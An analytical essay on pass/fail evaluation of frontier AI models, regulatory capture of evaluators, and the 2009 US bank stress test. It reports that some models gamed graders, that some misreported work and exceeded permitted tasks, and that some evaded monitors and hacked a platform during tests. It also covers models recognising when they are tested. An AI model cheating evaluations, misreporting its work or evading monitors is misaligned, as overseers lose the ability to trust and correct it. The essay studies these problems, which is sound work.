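# Third-party pass/fail evaluation of frontier AI models, and how such regimes are captured

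## What a pass/fail evaluation regime is, and what capture means

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art. Developers are the companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model that helps a programmer or a biologist might also help somebody break into a computer network or make a weapon, so developers try to find out what a new model can do before releasing it.

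In an evaluation, researchers usually put a series of questions or scenarios to a model and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a September 2026 report by the American public broadcaster. Some evaluations measure ability in a field such as hacking. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying, and a few examine the company's own safety procedures. Developers run many evaluations themselves. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations, such as the prominent nonprofits SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Andrew Freedman, who heads a group that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that only a few dozen such organisations exist worldwide.

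Most evaluations describe what the model did. A pass/fail regime also sets a threshold and a consequence for failing. Bank stress tests, which calculate whether a bank would keep enough capital in a severe recession, are an example from outside AI.

### The six parts of a regime

Every pass/fail evaluation regime has something to test, a threshold for passing, a tester, someone who pays for the test, a rule about what gets published, and a consequence tied to the result. A flaw in any one of these can make the regime ineffective, even if the other five are sound.

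The object might be the bare model, the model together with its safeguards, or the whole company. Brundage and colleagues argue for the company, because a model that the developer never releases can still do harm, and because a thief can steal a model that passed every test. They also point out that a developer keeps changing its systems, so that an accurate finding may mislead within days or weeks. (Several of these authors work for organisations that would do the auditing they recommend, which is worth knowing when reading their case for more of it.)

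Someone other than the tester can choose the threshold, but the party being evaluated probably should not. Van Loo (2022), in *Stress Testing Governance*, found that government agencies left to design their own emergency exercises often do so in ways that obscure their failures. The tester can be a public body, a nonprofit, a commercial firm or a university group. The payer can be the developer, the state or a philanthropist, and payment need not be in cash. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it can use their products without paying for all the computing power.

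Developers usually report evaluation results in a "system card" that accompanies a new model, often with little detail about the methods. Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a summarised or redacted version and the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator.

A pass/fail regime also needs a consequence for a bad result. A developer might add safeguards or postpone the release, but under a voluntary arrangement it decides which to do, if either. In September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. That pledge does not by itself create a pass/fail regime, because it leaves open what a company must do after a bad result.

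### Two kinds of error

Any test of this sort will sometimes pass a dangerous model (a false pass) or fail a safe one (a false fail).

In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 10 are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. As a result, 17 models fail, of which eight are dangerous and nine are safe. The other 83 pass, including two dangerous ones.

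The comparison below keeps the same test but moves the threshold. The rates for the looser and stricter thresholds are invented, but real rates would change in the same direction.

| Threshold | Dangerous models caught | Safe models wrongly failed | Passes (of which dangerous) | Fails (of which safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 6 of 10 | 3 of 90 | 91 (4) | 9 (3) |
| As above | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 83 (2) | 17 (9) |
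| Stricter | 9 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 73 (1) | 27 (18) |

Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. Reducing both requires a better test, which for AI models depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Poor elicitation lowers the scores of safe and dangerous models alike, so it has much the same effect as a looser threshold. But outsiders can see when the published threshold changes, and poor elicitation leaves it unchanged.

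In the original example, nine of the 17 failing models are safe, so a developer that protests its fail is right slightly more often than not, and the evaluator knows this. Even when everyone acts in good faith, an evaluator hears mostly about false fails, because a false fail immediately costs an identifiable company money and the company will complain. Any harm from a false pass comes later and falls largely on people who had no part in the test.

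### Capture

The modern theory of capture starts with the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly benefits them. The article does not use the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. One of Stigler's examples is a pass/fail line, the limit on truck weight that every American state had by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Stigler compared the limits across 48 states and found that states allowed heavier trucks where farms owned more of them, where railroads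 mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where more of the roads had a good surface.

The farm and railroad variables are consistent with interest groups having influenced the limits. But an honest highway engineer would have considered road quality, and a regression of this kind cannot show the motives of the people who set the limits.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to inferring a rule's purpose from who gains by it. By their definition, an industry captures regulation when it deliberately and repeatedly turns that regulation away from the public interest and toward its own interests. They also distinguish the capture that worried Stigler, in which firms obtain strict rules to keep out rivals, from what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or get regulators to enforce them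 feebly.

For AI, weak regulation seems a more pressing worry than companies using the rules against competitors. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed the use of rules against competitors. The paper defines capture as industry influence that produces a policy outcome against the public interest, and extends the idea to private auditors and model evaluators. In testing, capture is therefore the process by which those who set or run a test come to serve the interests of those it judges.

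Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the public still gains something from the regulation, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new scheme. Suppose industry pressure produced the looser threshold in the table. Four dangerous models would pass instead of two, but all ten would reach the market if there were no test. This is weak capture as long as people treat a pass with some caution. If customers and governments drop their own precautions because a model has passed, the looser test could do more harm than no test, which would be strong capture.

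### The channels

Money is an obvious means of capture. An evaluator that depends on developers' fees has a reason to keep them content, even without an explicit threat, if they can take their business elsewhere. Shopping among evaluators can also get a dangerous model passed without anyone being dishonest or even lenient. Suppose that each evaluator misses 20% of dangerous models and that their misses are independent. A developer with a dangerous model that hires two evaluators and publishes the better result gets a pass with probability 1 − 0.8², or 36%. With three evaluators, the probability is 49%. Real evaluators share methods, so their misses overlap and the true figures would be lower. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop such shopping, along with disclosure of financial ties. Those ties can include business unrelated to evaluation. The consulting firm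 Accenture, whose staff are to evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company, also works with Anthropic to promote the use of its products.

The prospect of a future job in industry influences evaluators more slowly. Carpenter and Moss recall a commissioner at an American telecommunications regulator who cast pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions and left just over a year later to become a vice-president at a regulated company. They call capture plausible in such a case but do not call it proven. In AI, so few people are qualified that a ban on moving between industry and evaluation would exclude a good deal of expertise. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people who know enough to do the work will probably have had some contact with the industry. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods in both directions,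 which seems a reasonable compromise, though it would further reduce the number of qualified people available.

An evaluator also depends on the developer for access and information, and for AI this may matter more than fees. Only the developer can provide an unreleased model, and it can decide when and for how long. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the model Astra before release, but that it got four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, 20 business days or more are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. With less time, evaluators do less elicitation, which leads to more false passes even when they are impartial. METR has acknowledged that its work with unreleased models gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Public officials have a similar problem. *Law Proofing the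 Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek expertise from the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests at stake.

Capture can also happen without payment, through a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. According to a summary of his argument on the economics site ProMarket, regulators lean toward the views of people they see as members of their own group, people they regard as higher in status, and people in their social circle. METR has disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some staff of AI companies, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with company staff. The disclosure doesn't show whether these ties changed any finding.

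Political pressure works by making regulators afraid. Carpenter and Moss describe regulators who want to serve the public but hold back because the industry threatens political or legal retaliation. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed pointed to a 2023 announcement by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that it would fund candidates who opposed what it considered misguided regulation. The expert said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. A public body that relies on those officials for its budget has more to fear from such pressure than a private evaluator does.

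It is hard to say how much influence passes through each channel. Agenda-setting (steering which problems policymakers discuss) came up in 15 of the 17 interview sessions, direct advocacy in 13 and information management in nine. These counts show how often experts thought a channel was important. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place well before the events of 2026. At the time, most of the experts did not believe US AI policy had been captured.

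### Capture, incompetence and honest disagreement

A bad result does not prove capture. Carpenter and Moss require three things to establish it: an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry, and deliberate industry action that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They apply this test to a famous 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission, because such a body would grow more inclined to the railroads' view as it aged. The letter contains a prediction by an interested party, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture.

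Recent work on AI has the same difficulty. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of industry influence in news articles about large AI events. They identified 27 patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. These patterns concern what companies do, but showing that a particular rule changed as a result requires a different kind of evidence.

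Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent is hard to apply when capture works through a shared outlook. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that the hard part was telling cultural capture from plain ideology, and Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that regulatory decisions always have more causes than an observer can separate. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases. Their standard seems right for accusing somebody of capture but too high for designing a regime, because nobody has to prove bad intent before forbidding developers to choose their own evaluators.

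Honest disagreement is also common in this field. The experts in the 2024 interviews named 14 goals for AI regulation. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them. But Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Two sincere evaluators could weigh these considerations differently and set different thresholds.

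Comparisons are more useful than the direction of the errors for telling apart incompetence, an honest view about risk, and capture. An incompetent bank examiner might err either way, but an incompetent tester of dangerous abilities mostly errs toward false passes, because a clumsy test is far more likely to miss an ability than to detect one that isn't there. Incompetence should affect all developers about equally and persist when someone else pays. An evaluator with an honest view about risk should put it in writing before the results are in, apply it to every developer, and keep to it when a result embarrasses a client. If the evaluator is captured, leniency should depend on its relationship with the developer: more passes for developers that pay or grant access, thresholds that move after a bad score, and findings that soften between draft and publication.

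A back-check, in which someone else repeats part of the evaluator's work, can show that a report was wrong but not, by itself, why. The most convincing evidence of the cause would come from changing who pays or who chooses the evaluator, while keeping the test and the threshold the same, and seeing whether the results change.

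## Frontier models measured against a danger line

Developers write most of the thresholds for frontier models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of 12 developers and finds capability thresholds in nine of them. Such a threshold describes something a model could do, or could help a person do, that would make severe harm more likely. Nine of the policies give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the developer to bringing out a model's full abilities during testing, and a threshold is of little use if testing doesn't bring them out.

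The law has mostly let developers choose where the danger line goes. California requires large developers to publish a framework that defines their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union asks signatories to its code of practice to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each field has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, while a model at the Critical level creates a new kind of risk.

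In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without a human once it is connected to laboratory equipment.

Anthropic's equivalent thresholds are CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. They replaced an older pair, which METR quotes in full. The lower one covered significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the upper one covered substantial help to a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. CB-1 and CB-2 therefore roughly correspond to OpenAI's High and Critical. However, a model that could make a known pathogen with no human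 involved would be Critical at OpenAI but would not obviously reach CB-2, which requires the weapon to be novel.

No test measures "meaningful help" directly, so OpenAI runs automated tests of related abilities and decides in advance what score on each would suggest a model may have crossed the line. It can then order slower work, such as laboratory studies or an outside evaluation. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and Europe, describes the final determination as a "holistic judgment".

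So the company can overrule the numbers, which has some advantages. Microsoft argues in its policy that qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while the science is young, and a fixed score can become useless once models reach the top of the scale. Judgement can also favour caution. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a danger line when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. But an outsider who sees only the published definitions would find it hard to show that a particular decision was wrong, so leniency is hard to detect.

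### What happened when a model crossed

OpenAI has changed both the definitions of its risk thresholds and the consequences of crossing them. Under the first version of its framework, a beta from December 2023, OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Under the 2025 version, it rates a model's ability and judges the safeguards separately. It can release a High model once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in the same version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

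The first real case came in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for release. Another reason for the pause was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. At that point OpenAI said it had still to revise its framework.

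OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed Astra at the Critical cyber level on 1 September, based on automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

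Two days later OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the protections, which include training against misuse and automatic monitoring whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also admitted that Astra had become harder to monitor. Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to.

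OpenAI paused some training, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August after putting new security requirements in place. Whether this counts as halting development, and so whether OpenAI followed its own rule, depends on when Astra became Critical and what a Critical standard requires. OpenAI decides both. In its favour, the company announced an unwelcome result about its own product and accepted delays because of it. A developer that wanted a false pass could easily have found that Astra fell just short. But the 1 September announcement already contained OpenAI's conclusion that its safeguards were good enough, so the public learned at the same time that the model had crossed the line and that this would not prevent its release.

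OpenAI was stricter with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the company dropped a release planned for October after its own tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. Astra sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its permitted tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will train the same base model further and use it for later GPT-6 models.

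This bar concerns how a model tends to behave, whereas the High and Critical levels concern what it can do. OpenAI therefore released a model that had crossed its most serious published threshold and withheld one that failed a behavior test for which the framework has no such level. I think both decisions are defensible, but nobody outside the company could have predicted them from the framework.

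OpenAI has since started to formalise these checks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and the board committee may oversee them, so the company still judges its own models.

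Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for what a model could do. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones carry on and the world may be no safer. OpenAI has a related clause that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI confirms this rigorously, says so publicly, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival.

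The argument from competition has some force, since one company's pause doesn't affect another company's models. But every developer in a close race can make the same argument, and that is when a developer most needs a reason to stop. Anthropic can still choose to slow down. It later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and described the decision as independent of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch. But choosing case by case whether to pause is different from being required to pause by a test result.

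### One model, three results

Even a clear threshold with a firm consequence needs a measured result to compare it with. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much that result can depend on a scoring rule.

METR measures what it calls a 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human would need for the tasks that a model completes half of the time, not how long the model can keep running. METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the chance of success is 50%.

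Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests used to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

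METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column below compares each estimate with a hypothetical danger line of 40 hours (about one working week), which no developer uses.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result against a 40-hour line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Pass |
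| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fail |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Fail |

The model and its answers are the same in every row, so whether Sol passes depends only on the scoring rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven full-time working weeks, while 11.3 hours would place Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

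The confidence interval for the lowest estimate reaches the 40-hour line, and the interval for the middle estimate runs from well below it to more than five years of full-time work. A regime that failed a model only when the whole interval lay above 40 hours would pass Sol on the middle estimate. If the regime instead required the whole interval to lie below 40 hours, Sol would be borderline at best, even on the lowest estimate. Anyone setting a threshold for such a measurement should therefore also specify which end of the interval counts. METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was much tighter, at 2 hours 42 minutes with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

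There is no obviously correct way to score the cheating. Counting it as failure makes the estimate too low whenever Sol could have done the task honestly. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it did not do, although breaking into a grading system is itself a worrying skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. When comparing Sol with a danger line, I would treat the lowest estimate as a floor and the highest as a ceiling, and report the result as inconclusive.

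METR warned that none of the figures robustly measured Sol's capabilities, and that anything near 270 hours was far outside the range where its tasks are reliable. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, which requires fully automated AI research. That judgement may well be right, but METR based it on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI itself had supplied.

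METR published all three figures and had a standard scoring rule before it saw the results. A less careful evaluator could have picked a rule after seeing the results and reported only one figure, and the developer would have had no reason to complain if that figure had been 11.3.

### What a few runs can settle

Many danger tests report how often the model succeeded, which is a simpler result than a time horizon. These tests can be expensive, so evaluators may run them only a few times. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts.

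A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts has a measured success rate of 30%, but if the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The model could therefore usually fail or usually succeed. A second model with one success in ten attempts would have an interval from about 0.3% to 45%, so ten attempts each would not reliably show which model was more capable.

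If the threshold is whether a model can complete the attack at all, ten runs can still settle the question, because one genuine success is enough. But no number of failures can prove that the model is incapable. A model with a true success rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)¹⁰ chance of failing all ten runs, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. So a model with no successes in ten runs might still succeed about a quarter of the time.

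The same formula gives the number of clean runs needed for a stronger claim. To put the true rate below 1% with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs (0.99)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which takes 299 runs with no successes. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives approximately the same limit, so 30 runs give a limit of about 10% and 300 give about 1%.

These limits matter because an attacker can try repeatedly. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of getting through ten test runs without a success, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts with it has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker loses little by failing, ten runs without a success are weak evidence for a pass.

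More runs of the same test reduce only random error. Three hundred failures at one simulated attack are weak evidence that a model would fail at a different attack, or at the same attack with proper setup if the evaluator set the model up badly every time.

### How a careful count can still mislead

Elicitation means setting a model up well for testing. OpenAI says it tests with the highest settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. METR received a version of Sol without the usual restrictions, its unedited chain of thought, and a guide to OpenAI's own agent software. OpenAI still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

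Weak elicitation distorts results most when there are few runs. Suppose a model would succeed 20% of the time with good tools but only 10% with the tools the evaluator had time to build. The chance of seeing no successes in ten runs then rises from 11% to 35%.

Advance knowledge of a test can cause a false fail or a false pass. On a test of dangerous ability, a model trained on the answers will look more capable than it is, which may cause it to fail wrongly. OpenAI's second version of ExploitBench was a sensible response to that problem. On a test of good behaviour, the same familiarity causes a false pass, since a developer can train a model, perhaps unintentionally, to refuse the exact requests the evaluator will use. OpenAI rightly checks that its models resist every trick found in earlier rounds of testing, but resisting known tricks is weaker evidence that a model will resist new ones.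 Evaluators can protect themselves by keeping some questions secret and replacing them often, although a developer that hosts the test on its own systems may still see them.

Dan Selsam warned that a model may recognise when it is being tested. A good score could then mean either that the model is safe or that it has learned what evaluators want to see. Under OpenAI's framework, staff are to use methods that overcome deliberate underperformance, or else assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

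In its report on Sol, METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had been able to catch it and had passed on information about incidents. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra came soon afterwards and showed that kind of improvement. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task, Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Better training is a plausible explanation, but Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol, so its clean record is weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same record from a more transparent model. METR thinks evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether a model is better trained or has learned to avoid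 detection, and they do not get that access in a traditional test before release.

Selective reporting can make accurate results misleading. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It found that a few large developers could test many private variants and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 variants were equally good and each score contained random error, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high.

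Developers want high scores in a ranking, but a developer facing a danger line would prefer a low one. It could test several versions of a model, report the one that scored lowest, and then release a slightly different version. It could also choose the scoring rule, as Sol's three results show, or the evaluator. The remedy is to register the version, the number of runs and the scoring rule before testing starts, and to publish every result. This would add little to the cost of testing.

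### A shared line

By late 2026 OpenAI was arguing for thresholds shared by all developers. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common measures of progress in an essay on 22 November. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, then proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The first threshold would emphasize whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

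OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester records the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next, averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and takes the exponential of the average. If the model gave every correct piece a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Lower values mean better prediction, so a danger line would be a value a model must not fall below without stronger safeguards.

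Unlike "meaningful help", this measure is a number. It also needs no simulated attack, and cheating of Sol's kind would not affect it. But perplexity depends on which text the tester chooses and how the model splits it into pieces. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledges that values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore have very different abilities.

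OpenAI has published its own models' progress on the measure, but the values come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. An independent body could verify them if it held a secret collection of text and ran the calculation itself. It would need access to the probabilities inside each developer's models, including unreleased ones.

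## The 2009 US bank stress test: a pass mark that was believed

Bank regulators already have much of what a shared AI threshold would need: a common measure, a right to see firms' internal records, and staff who can check them. US regulators used these in a public test in early 2009, during a financial panic. Investors did not know what many bank assets were worth, which banks held the worst of them, or what the government would do with a bank that ran short of capital. When the government announced the test on 10 February, some analysts feared it would use the results to close or nationalise weak banks. Others expected a whitewash (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010, *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*).

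Three months later the regulators announced that ten of the 19 largest banks needed more capital, and the failing banks' shares rose.

### From scenario to shortfall

A bank's capital is roughly the money it does not have to pay back, which comes mostly from shareholders. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The test, officially the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, estimated how much capital each bank would have left after two bad years.

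The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, ran the test with two other federal regulators. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009), dated 24 April, describes the method, and a companion paper with the same main title, published on 7 May (Federal Reserve, 2009), gives the results. The test included every domestic bank holding company with more than $100 billion in assets. These 19 firms held two-thirds of the banking system's assets and more than half of its loans.

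The regulators wrote two scenarios:

| | Baseline, 2009 | Baseline, 2010 | More adverse, 2009 | More adverse, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −2.0% | 2.1% | −3.3% | 0.5% |
| Average unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Change in house prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

The baseline for growth and unemployment was the average of three published sets of private forecasts. Based on forecasters' past errors, the Fed put the chance that unemployment in 2010 would be at least as high as in the adverse scenario at roughly 10%. The Fed did not intend that scenario as a worst case, and it became more likely while the test was running. By late April, forecasters expected 9.3% unemployment in 2010, a third of the way from the baseline to the adverse figure.

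Each bank then estimated its own losses in 12 categories of loan. The regulators supplied a range of loss rates for each category, such as 18–20% of credit card loans over two years in the adverse scenario, and a bank needed strong evidence to estimate losses below the range. Five firms with large trading businesses also calculated what they would lose if markets moved as they had in the second half of 2008.

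More than 150 supervisors, economists and analysts checked these estimates against their own models and the other banks' figures. When they forecast lower revenue than a bank did, they used their own forecast. The banks produced the first draft of every number, but they did not grade themselves.

The last step was to compare each bank's remaining capital with its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Tier 1 capital, which includes common shares and some other instruments such as preferred shares, had to be at least 6% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2010, and common equity alone had to be at least 4%.

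A bank could meet one threshold and miss the other. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $100 billion of Tier 1 capital, half of it common equity. In the adverse scenario it loses $80 billion and earns $50 billion. Tax relief at the 35% rate the Fed used reduces the net loss from $30 billion to $19.5 billion, and dividends on preferred shares cost another $2.5 billion. The bank ends with $78 billion of Tier 1 capital, or 7.8% of risk-weighted assets, which is above the 6% threshold. But all $22 billion came out of common equity, leaving $28 billion, or 2.8%, so the bank needs $12 billion more to reach the 4% threshold for common equity.

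Most of the failing banks fell short because too little of their Tier 1 capital was in common shares. The Federal Reserve found this shortfall at ten banks, but almost no shortage of Tier 1 capital overall. If the regulators had applied only the 6% Tier 1 minimum, they would have had very little shortfall to report.

### What the regulators published

In the adverse scenario, the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion over two years. Their loans would lose 9.1% of their value, which is more than US banks lost in the worst years of the 1930s. The 9.1% was built up from estimates for each bank's loan portfolio, so the rates differed between banks. American Express's was 14.3% and Morgan Stanley's was 0.4%.

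The ten banks' shortfall, measured at the end of 2008, was $185 billion. The Fed then subtracted $110 billion for capital they had since raised or arranged to raise and for their results in the first quarter of 2009, leaving the headline figure of $75 billion. Bank of America needed $33.9 billion of this, Wells Fargo $13.7 billion, the car-finance company GMAC $11.5 billion and Citigroup $5.5 billion. The other six needed $10 billion between them.

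US regulators normally keep their examinations of banks confidential. For the 2009 stress test, they published each bank's losses by category, its expected revenue and its shortfall, because they thought greater openness would do more to restore confidence. A bank with a shortfall had 30 days to write a plan for raising the capital and six months to carry it out.

The stress test was in substance a pass/fail regime with an unusually mild penalty: a bank below the required capital level had to raise more. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, had told Congress in February that the outcome was "not going to be fail or pass", by which he meant that the government would not use the results to nationalise any bank.

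### What investors learned

Peristiani and colleagues used share prices to find out whether the test gave investors new information. They studied four events: the announcement on 10 February; the clarification on 23–25 February, when the Treasury explained its terms for providing capital and Bernanke ruled out nationalisation; the method paper in April; and the results in May.

They first estimated how each bank's shares normally moved with an index of financial companies, using data from July 2006 to June 2007, before the crisis. The abnormal return on a given day is the part that this relationship does not predict:

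abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × index return)

Here β is how strongly the bank's shares usually follow the index and α is their average drift. If β is 1.2, α is zero and the index rises 5%, the shares should rise 6%. If they rise 10%, the abnormal return is 4%. Peristiani and colleagues added up these returns over three days around each event and compared the nine failing banks that had traded shares with the nine that passed. (GMAC had none.)

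The announcement had no clear effect, and the method paper had almost none on the tested banks. The clarification and the results each raised the failing banks' shares sharply and left the others' roughly unchanged. Regulators had not yet named any failing bank in February, so investors must have largely worked out for themselves which banks were weak.

A bank's shares might rise on the news that it lacks capital if investors had feared worse. To test this explanation, Peristiani and colleagues used each bank's abnormal return during the clarification to measure the shortfall investors had expected. They reasoned that a promise about the treatment of failing banks matters only to banks that people expect to fail. After they controlled for the expected shortfall, banks with larger announced shortfalls had lower returns. Investors had known which banks would fall short but not by how much.

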